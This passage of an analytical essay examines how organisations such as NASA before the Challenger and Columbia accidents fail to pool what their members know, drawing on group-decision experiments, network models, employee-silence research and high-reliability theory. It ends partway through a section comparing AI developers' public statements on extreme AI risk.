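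The flight record supported the engineers. A range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. The shuttle used two such rockets, which doubles the risk. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. If they meant the latter, the figure of 1 in 100,000 was a requirement rather than a forecast.

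The engineers also disagreed among themselves. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300, an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100, and NASA management again said 1 in 100,000. Rocketdyne's estimate was therefore closer, in ratio, to management's than to that of the Marshall engineers.

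The two pooling rules give very different results when applied to the extreme estimates for the whole shuttle, weighted equally. The table also shows what each figure would imply for the 135 flights the shuttles eventually made, if the risk stayed constant.

| | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | about 1 in a million |
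| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |
| Linear pool | about 1 in 200 | 0.68 | 15% |
| Geometric pool | about 1 in 3,150 | 0.04 | 0.09% |

With equal weights, the linear pool is roughly half the engineers' estimate and would barely change if management's were even smaller. The geometric pool is about as many times smaller than the engineers' estimate as it is larger than management's. If the engineers get only a tenth of the weight, the linear pool drops to about 1 in 1,000 and the geometric pool to about 1 in 50,000. Nobody at NASA had chosen a rule or a set of weights, so there is little reason to treat any of these numbers as what NASA believed.

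NASA lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The engineers' figure makes that record about 260,000 times as likely as management's does. Even the engineers may have been too optimistic in 1986. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a retrospective NASA study, uses a late risk model and 30 years of flights to estimate how dangerous the shuttle had been at earlier milestones. It treats the shuttle's reliability as growing as NASA learned from flying it. If the shuttle did become safer, the average of 1 in 68 understates the risk of the early flights, and *Challenger* was lost on the 25th. But the model draws on lessons from both accidents, so its estimates aren't evidence of what anyone believed at the time.

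Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. Managers may have exaggerated to keep the government's money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. On Lackey's account, the figure would be a lie in the first case and a mistake in the second. Testimony about the night before the launch helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations, at least for the part of the shuttle that failed.

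### The eve of the *Challenger* launch

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them, with a secondary ring backing up the primary one. After several flights, engineers found that hot gas had eroded a primary ring or blown past it. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company in Utah that made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and that flight had produced the worst leakage.

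Thiokol's engineers raised the problem with NASA by telephone. Testimony in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, shows that people disagreed even about what they had heard. On the first call, at 5.45 p.m., Judson Lovingood of Marshall understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only that some questions needed looking into. The call did not create even mutual knowledge of what Thiokol wanted, although a joint call should come close to creating common knowledge.

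A second call began at 8.45 p.m. and linked Thiokol with Marshall in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold would harden the rubber, so that sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. The primary ring might then seal too late for the secondary ring to take over. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F.

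George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by this but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected to inventing a temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked far more, but admitted he could not quantify his concern.

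Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went on arguing until they felt that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided to recommend the launch. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that the shuttle was ready to fly, but that night they had tried to prove that it was not ready and could not do it.

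When the call resumed, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke, and over the telephone the silence sounded like agreement. The Thiokol engineers had made their last objections while the line was muted. Hardy testified that none of his advisers had disagreed with him, but the Rogers Commission concluded that at least some Marshall engineers shared Thiokol's doubts about the joint.

Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, at about 11.30 p.m. They discussed the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, the launch director and the associate administrator for space flight all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

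### How erosion became normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the decision to launch makes sense only as the last in a long series of decisions. Her explanation has three parts.

Vaughan's best-known idea is the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to treat departures from its own standards as normal. The boosters' design allowed for no erosion of the O-rings. When engineers first found some, they treated it as a sign of danger. After analysing it, they concluded that the joint could tolerate that much damage and recommended flying again, and officials recorded the risk as acceptable. The next case of similar damage fell within their experience. When worse damage appeared, they repeated the analysis and extended the limit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which draws on Vaughan's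 work, compares the engineers' experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to fit each larger deviation.

One of Feynman's examples shows how reasonable such a step could sound. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In a test, the ring had failed only when the cut was as deep as the full radius, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam has cracked a third of the way through. Nobody designed the beam to crack, so the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

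Vaughan's second element, the culture of production, explains why people kept choosing to fly. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising frequent flights at low cost. In her account, engineers and managers came to see keeping to schedules and budgets as part of doing their jobs properly, so they did not feel they were trading safety for speed. Most missions also had technical problems, and engineers looked at each incident of erosion separately, often with several flights without erosion in between.

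The third element is structural secrecy. Before each flight, contractors certified their parts in writing to project managers at NASA's centres. Those managers reported to the programme manager, Aldrich, who reported to the associate administrator. Each level condensed the information it received. Aldrich later searched the reports that had reached his office. An early one gave measurements of the erosion and expressed limited concern. The next to mention it, in early 1985, only referred back to those measurements, and later ones noted only that erosion had happened again and was not a concern. Aldrich also did not receive separate reports of each incident, because the booster project no longer classed erosion as an anomaly.

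In July 1985 Mulloy placed a formal restriction on launches because of the seals, then waived it for six flights in a row. According to the Rogers Commission, neither Aldrich nor the associate administrator knew about the restriction or the waivers. The readiness paperwork for *Challenger*'s last flight was several inches thick and did not mention any trouble with the O-rings. This could happen without a conspiracy because summaries tend to leave out problems that people regard as solved, and Marshall's managers regarded this one as solved.

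### Did managers knowingly override a warning?

The Rogers Commission took a harsher view, concluding that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. Many people have concluded that managers knew the launch was dangerous and went ahead anyway.

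The managers knew that they had received a warning, but there is little sign that they believed it. The Commission found that Marshall's project managers thought there was ample margin to fly with eroded O-rings. Hardy promised not to overrule Thiokol, which someone determined to launch regardless of the danger would be unlikely to do. Boisjoly had also accepted the case for flying in normal temperatures, and took the chart setting out that case from an earlier presentation. Feynman likened the repeated flights to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill, whereas NASA had declared each flight safe in its reviews.

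Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than the final evening. When Mason told Lund to change hats, he was asking him to decide on some basis other than his engineering judgement. Structural secrecy is supposed to hide information without anyone intending it, but Reinartz confirmed that he personally decided not to take the matter to Aldrich, although Lovingood had advised him to. Mulloy defended himself by saying that his level of management had resolved the issue without breaking any launch rule. Aldrich thought the programme's requirements obliged Marshall's managers to report critical problems upwards. Those managers probably did believe that the joint would hold, which would explain why they saw no need to tell anyone that others had doubted it.

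Sincere belief does not excuse the standard of proof they applied. At the hearing, Feynman asked Boisjoly whether he had been trying to prove that the seals would fail. Boisjoly said yes, and Feynman pointed out that he could not have succeeded, because five of the six seals did not fail. An engineer who correctly thought the launch far too risky could not have met that standard. Marshall's managers should have asked how confident everyone was that the joint would seal, a question Thiokol's engineers could have answered.

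### The foam that hit *Columbia*

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds into *Columbia*'s last launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. It broke through the wing's leading edge, which was made of heat-resistant panels of reinforced carbon-carbon. When the shuttle returned to the atmosphere 16 days later, hot air entered the hole and melted the wing's structure.

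Foam had hit shuttles many times, and NASA had come to regard the damage as a maintenance problem. After a large piece came off one part of the tank in October 2002, managers for the first time declined to class foam loss from that part as an anomaly. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing *Columbia*'s mission, wrote in an email during the flight that the argument for continuing to fly after that incident "was lousy then and still is". She had attended the review that accepted the argument, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that she had not questioned it at the time. This resembles Gilbert's account of joint commitment, in which people go along with a group's view they privately doubt.

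Engineers on the Debris Assessment Team studied the strike. Their software, Crater, had been tested on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam measured about 1,200. Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's protective tiles. The engineers discounted this result because the program had overestimated the damage in tests on small pieces. They wanted a photograph of the wing, which the military might have been able to take. Three requests for images went through different parts of the organisation.

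| Day of flight | Who asked | Whom they asked | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Head of the group that examined the launch film | A shuttle manager at Kennedy | In person |
| 6 | Manager at a contractor, United Space Alliance | Head of shuttle systems integration | By telephone |
| 6 | Rodney Rocha, for the Debris Assessment Team | A manager in the engineering department | By email |

The first two led to calls to the Department of Defense. When Ham heard about them, she asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and none did. She never asked the team analysing the strike. NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it.

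The Debris Assessment Team took this as a final answer to its own request, although Ham was partly responding to other requests. A NASA presentation says that the refusals confused the team and started rumours. A contractor's manager had said that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need", and when investigators later asked what this meant, most of the team shrugged. The engineers needed the photographs to judge how serious the damage was, but to get them they would have had to show that it was serious. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his managers.

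The team presented its findings in a 40-minute briefing at 7 a.m. on 24 January, to a room so full that engineers stood in the hallway. An hour later, the manager who had received the briefing summarised it for Ham's team in about three minutes, without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but said that the analysis had found no safety-of-flight issue. Ham repeated the conclusion and moved on, and the official minutes did not mention the strike. The engineers had also made a major limitation of their analysis easy to miss. One of their slides had a heading about how conservative the test data were, and they noted only in its last lines that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests.

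The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw several similarities to *Challenger*, including that engineers had to prove that something was unsafe. But the engineers' beliefs were different this time. On 27 January a manager asked Rocha and several others whether they agreed that there was no safety-of-flight issue. They all said yes, although they knew that most of the engineers involved still wanted photographs. They shared the managers' conclusion but were much less sure of it, and each summary included the conclusion but left out the doubts. The Board also found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one that booster engineers had written before 1986. *Columbia* is therefore a weaker example than *Challenger* of managers overruling dissent, but it better illustrates how an organisation can lose track of how uncertain its own experts are.

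### What NASA believed

NASA had a clear official position before each shuttle accident. In January 1986 it had certified *Challenger* as ready to fly, and in January 2003 it recorded that the foam strike on *Columbia* was not a safety-of-flight issue. Neither statement included a probability, so engineers who put the risk at 1 in 100 and managers who put it at 1 in 100,000 could both have signed the *Challenger* certification.

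In 1986 there was no shared belief about the overall risk of losing a shuttle. Opinion was also divided on the cold joints. Thiokol's engineers thought the launch too dangerous, Marshall's managers thought it safe, and the most senior officials had no view because they had never heard of the dispute. In 2003 most of those involved seem to have shared the belief that *Columbia* would get home, though with very different degrees of confidence.

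What NASA accepted as a basis for action is less obvious. An organisation could accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing a shuttle and still launch it with a crew of test pilots who knew the odds. But *Challenger* carried a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, and Feynman complained that NASA was encouraging ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. This fits management's figure better than the engineers'. In 2003 NASA brought *Columbia* home as though the wing were sound, but this is weak evidence that its managers were confident, because Ham also said that nothing could be done about any damage, and someone who believes that has little reason to look for it. The Board later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle, *Atlantis*, would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had confirmed the damage within the first week.

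NASA had no single belief about the risk before either accident, but pooling its members' knowledge would have helped more in 1986 than in 2003. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials in charge would have launched *Challenger* if they had known all the facts that others knew. Nobody knew that *Columbia* had a hole in its wing, so pooling everyone's information could only have shown them that they needed to photograph the wing.

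## Why do teams fail to combine what they know, and does agreement help?

Hierarchy and contracts helped keep people at NASA from pooling what they knew. Psychologists have removed those obstacles in laboratory experiments, where they put a few people of equal rank in a room, give each of them part of the evidence and ask for a joint decision. The groups still usually miss the answer that their combined evidence supports.

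### Hidden profiles

A hidden profile is a group task in which members can find the best answer only by sharing facts that each of them alone knows. Suppose three engineers have to decide whether to launch a product. Of the eleven relevant facts, all of equal weight, four favour launching (L1 to L4) and seven favour delay (D1 to D7).

| | Facts for launching | Facts for delay | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
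| Engineer 1 | L1, L2, L3, L4 | D1, D2, D3 | Launch |
| Engineer 2 | L1, L2, L3, L4 | D1, D4, D5 | Launch |
| Engineer 3 | L1, L2, L3, L4 | D1, D6, D7 | Launch |
| All three together | 4 facts | 7 facts | Delay |

Each engineer knows four facts that favour launching and three that favour delay, and is reassured to find that the other two also want to launch. They would have to list everything they knew to discover that, together, they have seven facts for delay and four for launching.

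The pattern comes from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which also explains why groups rarely make such a list. People mention only some of what they know, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each engineer has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any given fact, independently of the others, a fact known to all three comes up 66 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a fact known to only one. The average discussion then contains about 2.6 facts for launching and 2.5 for delay, even if all three engineers are impartial. In practice, people also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, which tilts the discussion further towards launching.

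Stasser and Titus tested this on 228 students, who met in groups of four to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, while B and C had four each. In some groups, everyone read the full descriptions. In the others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones, although the members together had all the information. The researchers warned everyone that other members might know different things.

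| | Full information for everyone | Information divided |
|---|---|---|
| Students preferring A before discussion | 67% | 23% |
| Students preferring A after discussion | 85% | 19% |
| Groups choosing A | 83% of 18 | 18% of 38 |

When the information was divided, discussion slightly reduced support for A, the best candidate. Afterwards students remembered more of the winner's good points than they had before, though most of them had known those points all along. Seven of these groups chose A, but each happened to include at least two people who had favoured A from the start. Stasser and Titus had expected groups to search harder if their information split them between B and C, but the split made no difference. This suggests that disagreement does not help much when nobody is arguing for the right answer.

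The largest meta-analysis of such experiments, by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more of the facts that everyone had than of the facts that only one member had, by about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were also eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, as *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports. If that is a ratio of odds, as is usual in such analyses, a group that would succeed 80 per cent of the time with full information would succeed about 33 per cent of the time with a hidden profile. Larger groups tended to talk for longer and spend more of that time on shared facts. A later meta-analysis, *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect*, covers only nine experiments by its own authors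 and concentrates on gender, so it does little to change these estimates.

Repeating what everyone in a group knows does not make up for leaving out what only some members know. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and found that only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected decision quality. But even discussing every fact may not be enough. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people misleading partial information about job applicants and then a transcript of a discussion containing all the facts. Although they worked alone, with no group to please, they hardly ever found the best applicant, because they had already formed a preference and it influenced how they judged the new facts.

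The same failure occurs in groups of AI models. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 hidden profile tasks for language models, some adapted from the experiments that Lu and colleagues reviewed. The models consistently failed to pool their clues. *Consilience* (2026) warns that adding models or rounds of discussion does not reliably help. These models have no careers to protect, which suggests that fear and office politics are not necessary for the failure, though they may make it worse.

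Laboratory tasks are artificial in that the experimenter chooses the facts to create a hidden profile. In an organisation, most unshared facts probably support the same conclusion as the shared ones or are irrelevant, so a group that follows its members' first impressions will often be right. The experiments show what happens when those impressions are wrong, but they cannot show how often this occurs in organisations.

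### Conclusions travel, evidence stays behind

Most organisations are too large for everyone to meet, so people send reports. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described uncertainty absorption, in which people draw inferences from evidence and pass on the inferences instead of the evidence. The recipient can do little to check the inference and mostly has to decide how far to trust the sender. Uncertainty absorption helps cause structural secrecy, and the short summary of the foam briefing during *Columbia*'s last flight is an example of it.

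Doubts are easily lost as they pass up an organisation, because each level has to repeat them. If five managers in turn each keep a doubt in their summary 80 per cent of the time, it reaches the top about a third of the time.

Economists' models of information cascades show how much evidence a group can fail to use even if everyone reasons perfectly. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) gives the example of people who each draw three marbles from a bag and then announce in turn whether they think it contains more red or more blue. They hear the earlier announcements but don't see the earlier draws. Suppose the first person draws two red and one blue, and says "red". The second draws two blue and one red, but can infer that the first drew at least two reds. Their six marbles must therefore be either three of each colour or four red and two blue, so the second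 person also says "red". The third person also draws two blue and one red, reasons in the same way and says "red", and so does everyone after that.

If ten people take part and the last nine all draw two blue marbles and one red, the group has drawn 19 blue marbles and 11 red. All ten announce "red". Anyone who heard only the announcements would think the evidence for red was overwhelming, when nearly all of it comes from one person's draw. If the ten had shown one another their marbles, they would have said "blue".

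According to Zollman, laboratory groups largely behave as the model predicts, although individuals do not reason exactly as it assumes. Some people trust their own draw more than they should, which helps those after them by revealing new evidence. But people also fail to realise that later announcements in a cascade add almost no information. An executive who receives sign-offs from ten departments may make the same mistake if each department could see that the earlier ones had signed.

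A simulation in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) suggests that people need to share their conclusions as well as their forecasts. Sixteen simulated scientists weighed the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston against the theory that they combine with oxygen. Eight observed how much gas was taken up, and the other eight observed the change in mass, about which the theories make different predictions. When the scientists shared only what they expected to observe under each theory, the first group favoured phlogiston and the second favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups settled on oxygen.

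Reporting a degree of confidence with a conclusion is therefore useful, but it can mislead a recipient who does not know what the confidence is based on. If two managers are both 90 per cent sure because they have read the same engineer's test, an executive may count that one test twice. A useful summary would give the conclusion, the confidence and the main evidence behind them, which would add only a few lines.

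### Silence and confidentiality

People also decide not to report things at all. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as finance, consulting and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior, and only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up.

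The most common topic was a colleague's or superior's poor performance, which 37.5 per cent of the interviewees mentioned. Thirty-five per cent mentioned problems with the organisation's processes or performance, and 20 per cent mentioned ethics or fairness. An employee of a non-profit organisation said that when there were holes in its research, "we generally don't say anything to the directors of the projects".

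| Expected result of speaking up | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Other people would see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| It would damage a relationship they relied on | 27.5% |
| It would change nothing | 25% |
| They would lose their job or a promotion, or suffer in some other way | 22.5% |
| It would harm or embarrass somebody else | 20% |

Formal protection for whistleblowers deals mainly with the fourth of these fears, punishment. It does little for an engineer who expects a manager to listen politely and do nothing, or who does not want to embarrass a predecessor.

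Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues also knew about the problem and were reluctant to mention it. The employees in these cases had something close to mutual knowledge, but the person who could act was not among them. Ten people who notice a hazard may be hardly more likely than one to get it reported, because their decisions are not independent. They have the same boss and have heard the same stories about what happened to the last person who complained. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of reporting the hazard, at least one would do so 89 per cent of the time.

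The interviews show that silence is common, but they don't measure how often people keep quiet about a danger to life. The interviewees were business students who had volunteered to talk about speaking to their superiors, and staying silent once in a job was enough to be counted. Feeling powerless may be one cause. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes an experiment and two surveys in which Morrison and two colleagues linked it to silence. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* adds that this effect was much weaker when employees thought their supervisor was open to suggestions. Changing how supervisors behave is therefore more promising than trying to make employees braver.

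Confidentiality differs from silence because the organisation has asked for it, often with good reason. Companies restrict access to trade secrets, customers' data and lawyers' advice, and governments restrict intelligence. As a result, people outside a team may not know what to ask for, and people inside may not know who needs what they know. Controlled experiments provide little evidence of how much harm this does, but in one well-documented case restrictions grew beyond their purpose. In late August 2001 the FBI began looking in the United States for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who two weeks later helped to hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon. An agent investigating an earlier attack by al-Qaeda asked to join the search. An analyst refused, citing the rules that separated intelligence work from criminal cases.

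The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that everyone involved had been confused about those rules, which would have let the agent search using all the available information. Nobody knows whether the agent would have found al-Mihdhar in time. When people are unsure what they may share, withholding is usually safer for them personally, because organisations punish leaks more readily than failures to pass information on. A team with restricted findings could reduce the damage by telling others what its work is about and whom to ask, without revealing the findings.

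### Knowing who knows what

Transactive memory is the psychologist Daniel Wegner's term for a system in which people divide up what they remember and also know who knows what. He first studied it in couples, where one partner might remember the birthdays and the other how the boiler works, and each knows what to ask the other. A group with a good transactive memory can use far more knowledge than any member has to remember.

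Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, tested the idea on groups of three assembling transistor radios. Some people learned the task with their group, while the rest learned it alone. A week later, each group recalled the procedure and then built a radio. People who had learned alone did this with strangers. The groups that had trained together remembered more and built better radios.

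The researchers also examined videotapes of the groups for three signs of transactive memory: whether members specialised in different parts of the task, worked together smoothly and trusted one another's knowledge of radios. Differences in these signs accounted for most of the benefit of training together. However, the groups that trained together had also had time to get to know one another. To address this, Moreland and colleagues ran a follow-up in which some people trained in one group and then built radios in another. These people did no better than those who had trained alone, so the benefit seems to come from knowing particular colleagues' skills rather than from learning in a group. Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that later research, in workplaces as well as laboratories, has consistently linked transactive memory to better performance.

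Transactive memory should help with hidden profiles because it lets people notice whose facts are missing. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups of three a murder mystery. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when each member had different ones. The strangers tended to pool their opinions about the verdict, while the acquaintances pooled their facts, which a group needs to do when its members hold different clues.

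How a manager presents the task also matters. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992) compared groups told that their clues were sufficient to identify the culprit with groups told that the clues might not be. When the crucial clues were not given to every member, 67 per cent of the groups told they had enough clues found the culprit, against 35 per cent of the others. People can stop once they agree if they think they are making a judgement call, but they keep looking if they think there is an answer to find. Opening a safety review by asking whether everyone is comfortable with a launch encourages people to treat the decision as a judgement call.

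Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies of information sharing, covering 4,795 groups, and found that teams that shared more performed better under every condition they compared. As The Psychologist reports, sharing facts that only one member had was particularly useful in structured, focused discussions, though teams tended to share least when they most needed to. Meeting in person may also matter. Lu and colleagues found no effect of the medium of communication, but in *Zooming in and Zoning out*, student teams made worse decisions on a hidden-profile task over Zoom than face to face.

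The radio experiment does not scale up easily. Three people have three working relationships to learn, while a thousand have almost 500,000. Large organisations rely on job titles, directories and people who have worked in several departments, and all of these go out of date when staff leave. Transactive memory also works only if somebody realises there is a question to ask. GM's recall reviewers in 2005 apparently never thought to ask about airbags. This is a reason to include somebody from each affected system in a review and ask them what would happen to their part if the fault occurred.

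### Can a group agree too soon?

Zollman became known for arguing that communicating more, the remedy suggested so far for divided knowledge, can backfire. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) describes four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who are choosing between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one. Each uses the treatment that seems more likely to be better. Only C and D think the new one probably is, so only they test it. The new treatment is better, but C and D both get mildly discouraging results, each 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better.

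| Researcher | Confidence in the new treatment at first | After seeing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

Nobody's confidence is now above 50 per cent, so all four go back to the old treatment. Since using it reveals nothing about the new one, they never discover their mistake. If D had seen only D's own result, D's confidence would have fallen to 56 per cent, so D would have continued testing, and better results might eventually have persuaded the others. The group failed, even though each researcher responded correctly to the evidence, because they all responded to the same unlucky results at the same time.

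Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds. In some groups, the members formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, while in others everyone saw all the results. The rings reached the truth more often but took much longer. Among groups of six, where Zollman could test every possible network, more connections generally meant faster learning and more mistakes.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor, 2017) replies that isolation helps only when the problem is very hard. In Zollman's simulations the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 per cent. It also shrank in larger groups. Among 100 researchers, at Zollman's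 original success rates, the ring found the truth in every run and the fully connected network in 99.12 per cent. The ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, however, and the connected network 20.

Zollman now accepts that the effect depends on how hard the problem is, and Rosenstock and colleagues agree with him that groups benefit from keeping several options open for a while. They disagree about how to do this. Sharing less data seems perverse when good data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have some members keep testing the unpopular option, or require a group to collect a set amount of data before it drops an option. Distrusting colleagues is a poor substitute, since simulated groups in *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) took longer to reach the truth when members discounted one another's evidence.

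The hard cases may be a small part of the range that Rosenstock and colleagues explored, but safety questions are often hard cases. Suppose one design fails once in 1,000 uses and another fails twice in 1,000. The better design has a 61 per cent chance of getting through 500 uses without a failure, and the worse one has a 37 per cent chance, so 500 uses without a failure are only weak evidence that a design is the better one. There are also usually few specialists who could tell the difference. An organisation that decides a hazard is not real tends to stop testing for it, just as Zollman's researchers abandon the new treatment.

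This is a reason to keep a second investigation going, but not to withhold results from the people who decide. Zollman's researchers can wait hundreds of rounds because a wrong choice in one round does no lasting harm. The officials who launched *Challenger* had one evening to decide. Before an irreversible decision, an organisation needs to gather everyone's evidence, and that evidence will be better if the people supplying it have not spent the previous year agreeing with one another. Hutchins's simulations suggest the same.

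### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than their work would lead one to expect. They called these high-reliability organisations. Their main examples were the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and a nuclear power station.

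Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, developed much of the theory with Roberts and later with Kathleen Sutcliffe. Weick had argued in 1987 that a strong shared culture lets an organisation centralise its priorities while leaving decisions to people on the spot. He was answering Perrow, who thought that no organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once. For example, sailors who all accept that a safe deck matters more than a fast launch can stop a launch without asking permission.

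In 1999 Weick, Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld listed habits that such organisations share. Their members treat small failures as signs of larger ones, pay close attention to front-line work, prepare to recover from surprises, and let whoever has the most relevant expertise make decisions, whatever their rank. They are also reluctant to simplify, so they distrust neat explanations, value colleagues with different experience and keep asking what an agreed account leaves out. According to this theory, members should agree strongly about what matters but much less about what is going on.

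One of their examples is a sailor who lost a tool on the deck of the carrier *Carl Vinson* and reported it. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so the crew sent the airborne planes to bases on land and searched the deck. The next day the sailor received a formal commendation. Everyone on board could see that reporting an embarrassing mistake had brought praise and changed what the crew did, which counters two of the fears that kept Milliken's interviewees quiet.

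It is harder to show that these habits cause safety. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records and looked for what they had in common, the reverse of the selection problem that Perrow saw in accident research. Other organisations may have had the same habits and still had disasters, or stayed safe without the habits. Questionnaires about safety climate allow a fairer comparison, but they measure only part of what the theory describes, mainly how much priority employees think safety gets.

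Leveson and colleagues object instead that the organisations in the original studies had easier problems than the theory implies. Carriers and air traffic controllers have slack because they can delay aircraft or send them elsewhere, as the *Carl Vinson* did. In Perrow's terms they are not tightly coupled, so their success does not refute his theory. Leveson and colleagues also point out that reliability is not the same as safety, since a crew can follow a procedure perfectly every time and still have an accident because the procedure is wrong.

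The most searching test is the political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which examined the American nuclear arsenal. The military had features that should have made it highly reliable, including leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training and a strong common culture. It never detonated a nuclear weapon by accident, but Sagan found a long series of close calls. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the warning to sound as the order to launch interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. The pilots had been told that there would be no practice alerts, so they believed a war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing the car's lights.

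The pilots' shared belief was reasonable, but it made the false alarm more dangerous because it ruled out the innocent explanation. Sagan also argued that a close-knit culture can weaken learning, because loyal members may want to protect their organisation's reputation even when they agree that safety comes first. After several close calls, the people involved blamed individuals or kept the details from outsiders.

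## Do AI developers share one belief about where their work leads?

People at the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) disagree in public about whether their own product could wipe out humanity, whereas the pilots at Volk Field agreed about the danger they were in. As with GM and NASA, what such a company "believes" could be its official position, its members' opinions, or what it accepts when it acts.

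### Official positions

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has compared what AI developers and their leaders say about extreme risks. The institute is not neutral, because it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The table shows its findings for four companies as of November 2025.

| Developer | The company | Its leaders |
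|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regularly warns of extreme risks | Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has spoken of threats to millions of lives |
| OpenAI | Treats the risks of superintelligence as "potentially catastrophic" | Sam Altman, the chief executive, spoke of "lights out for all of us" in 2023, but by 2025 expected the change to feel "impressive but manageable" |
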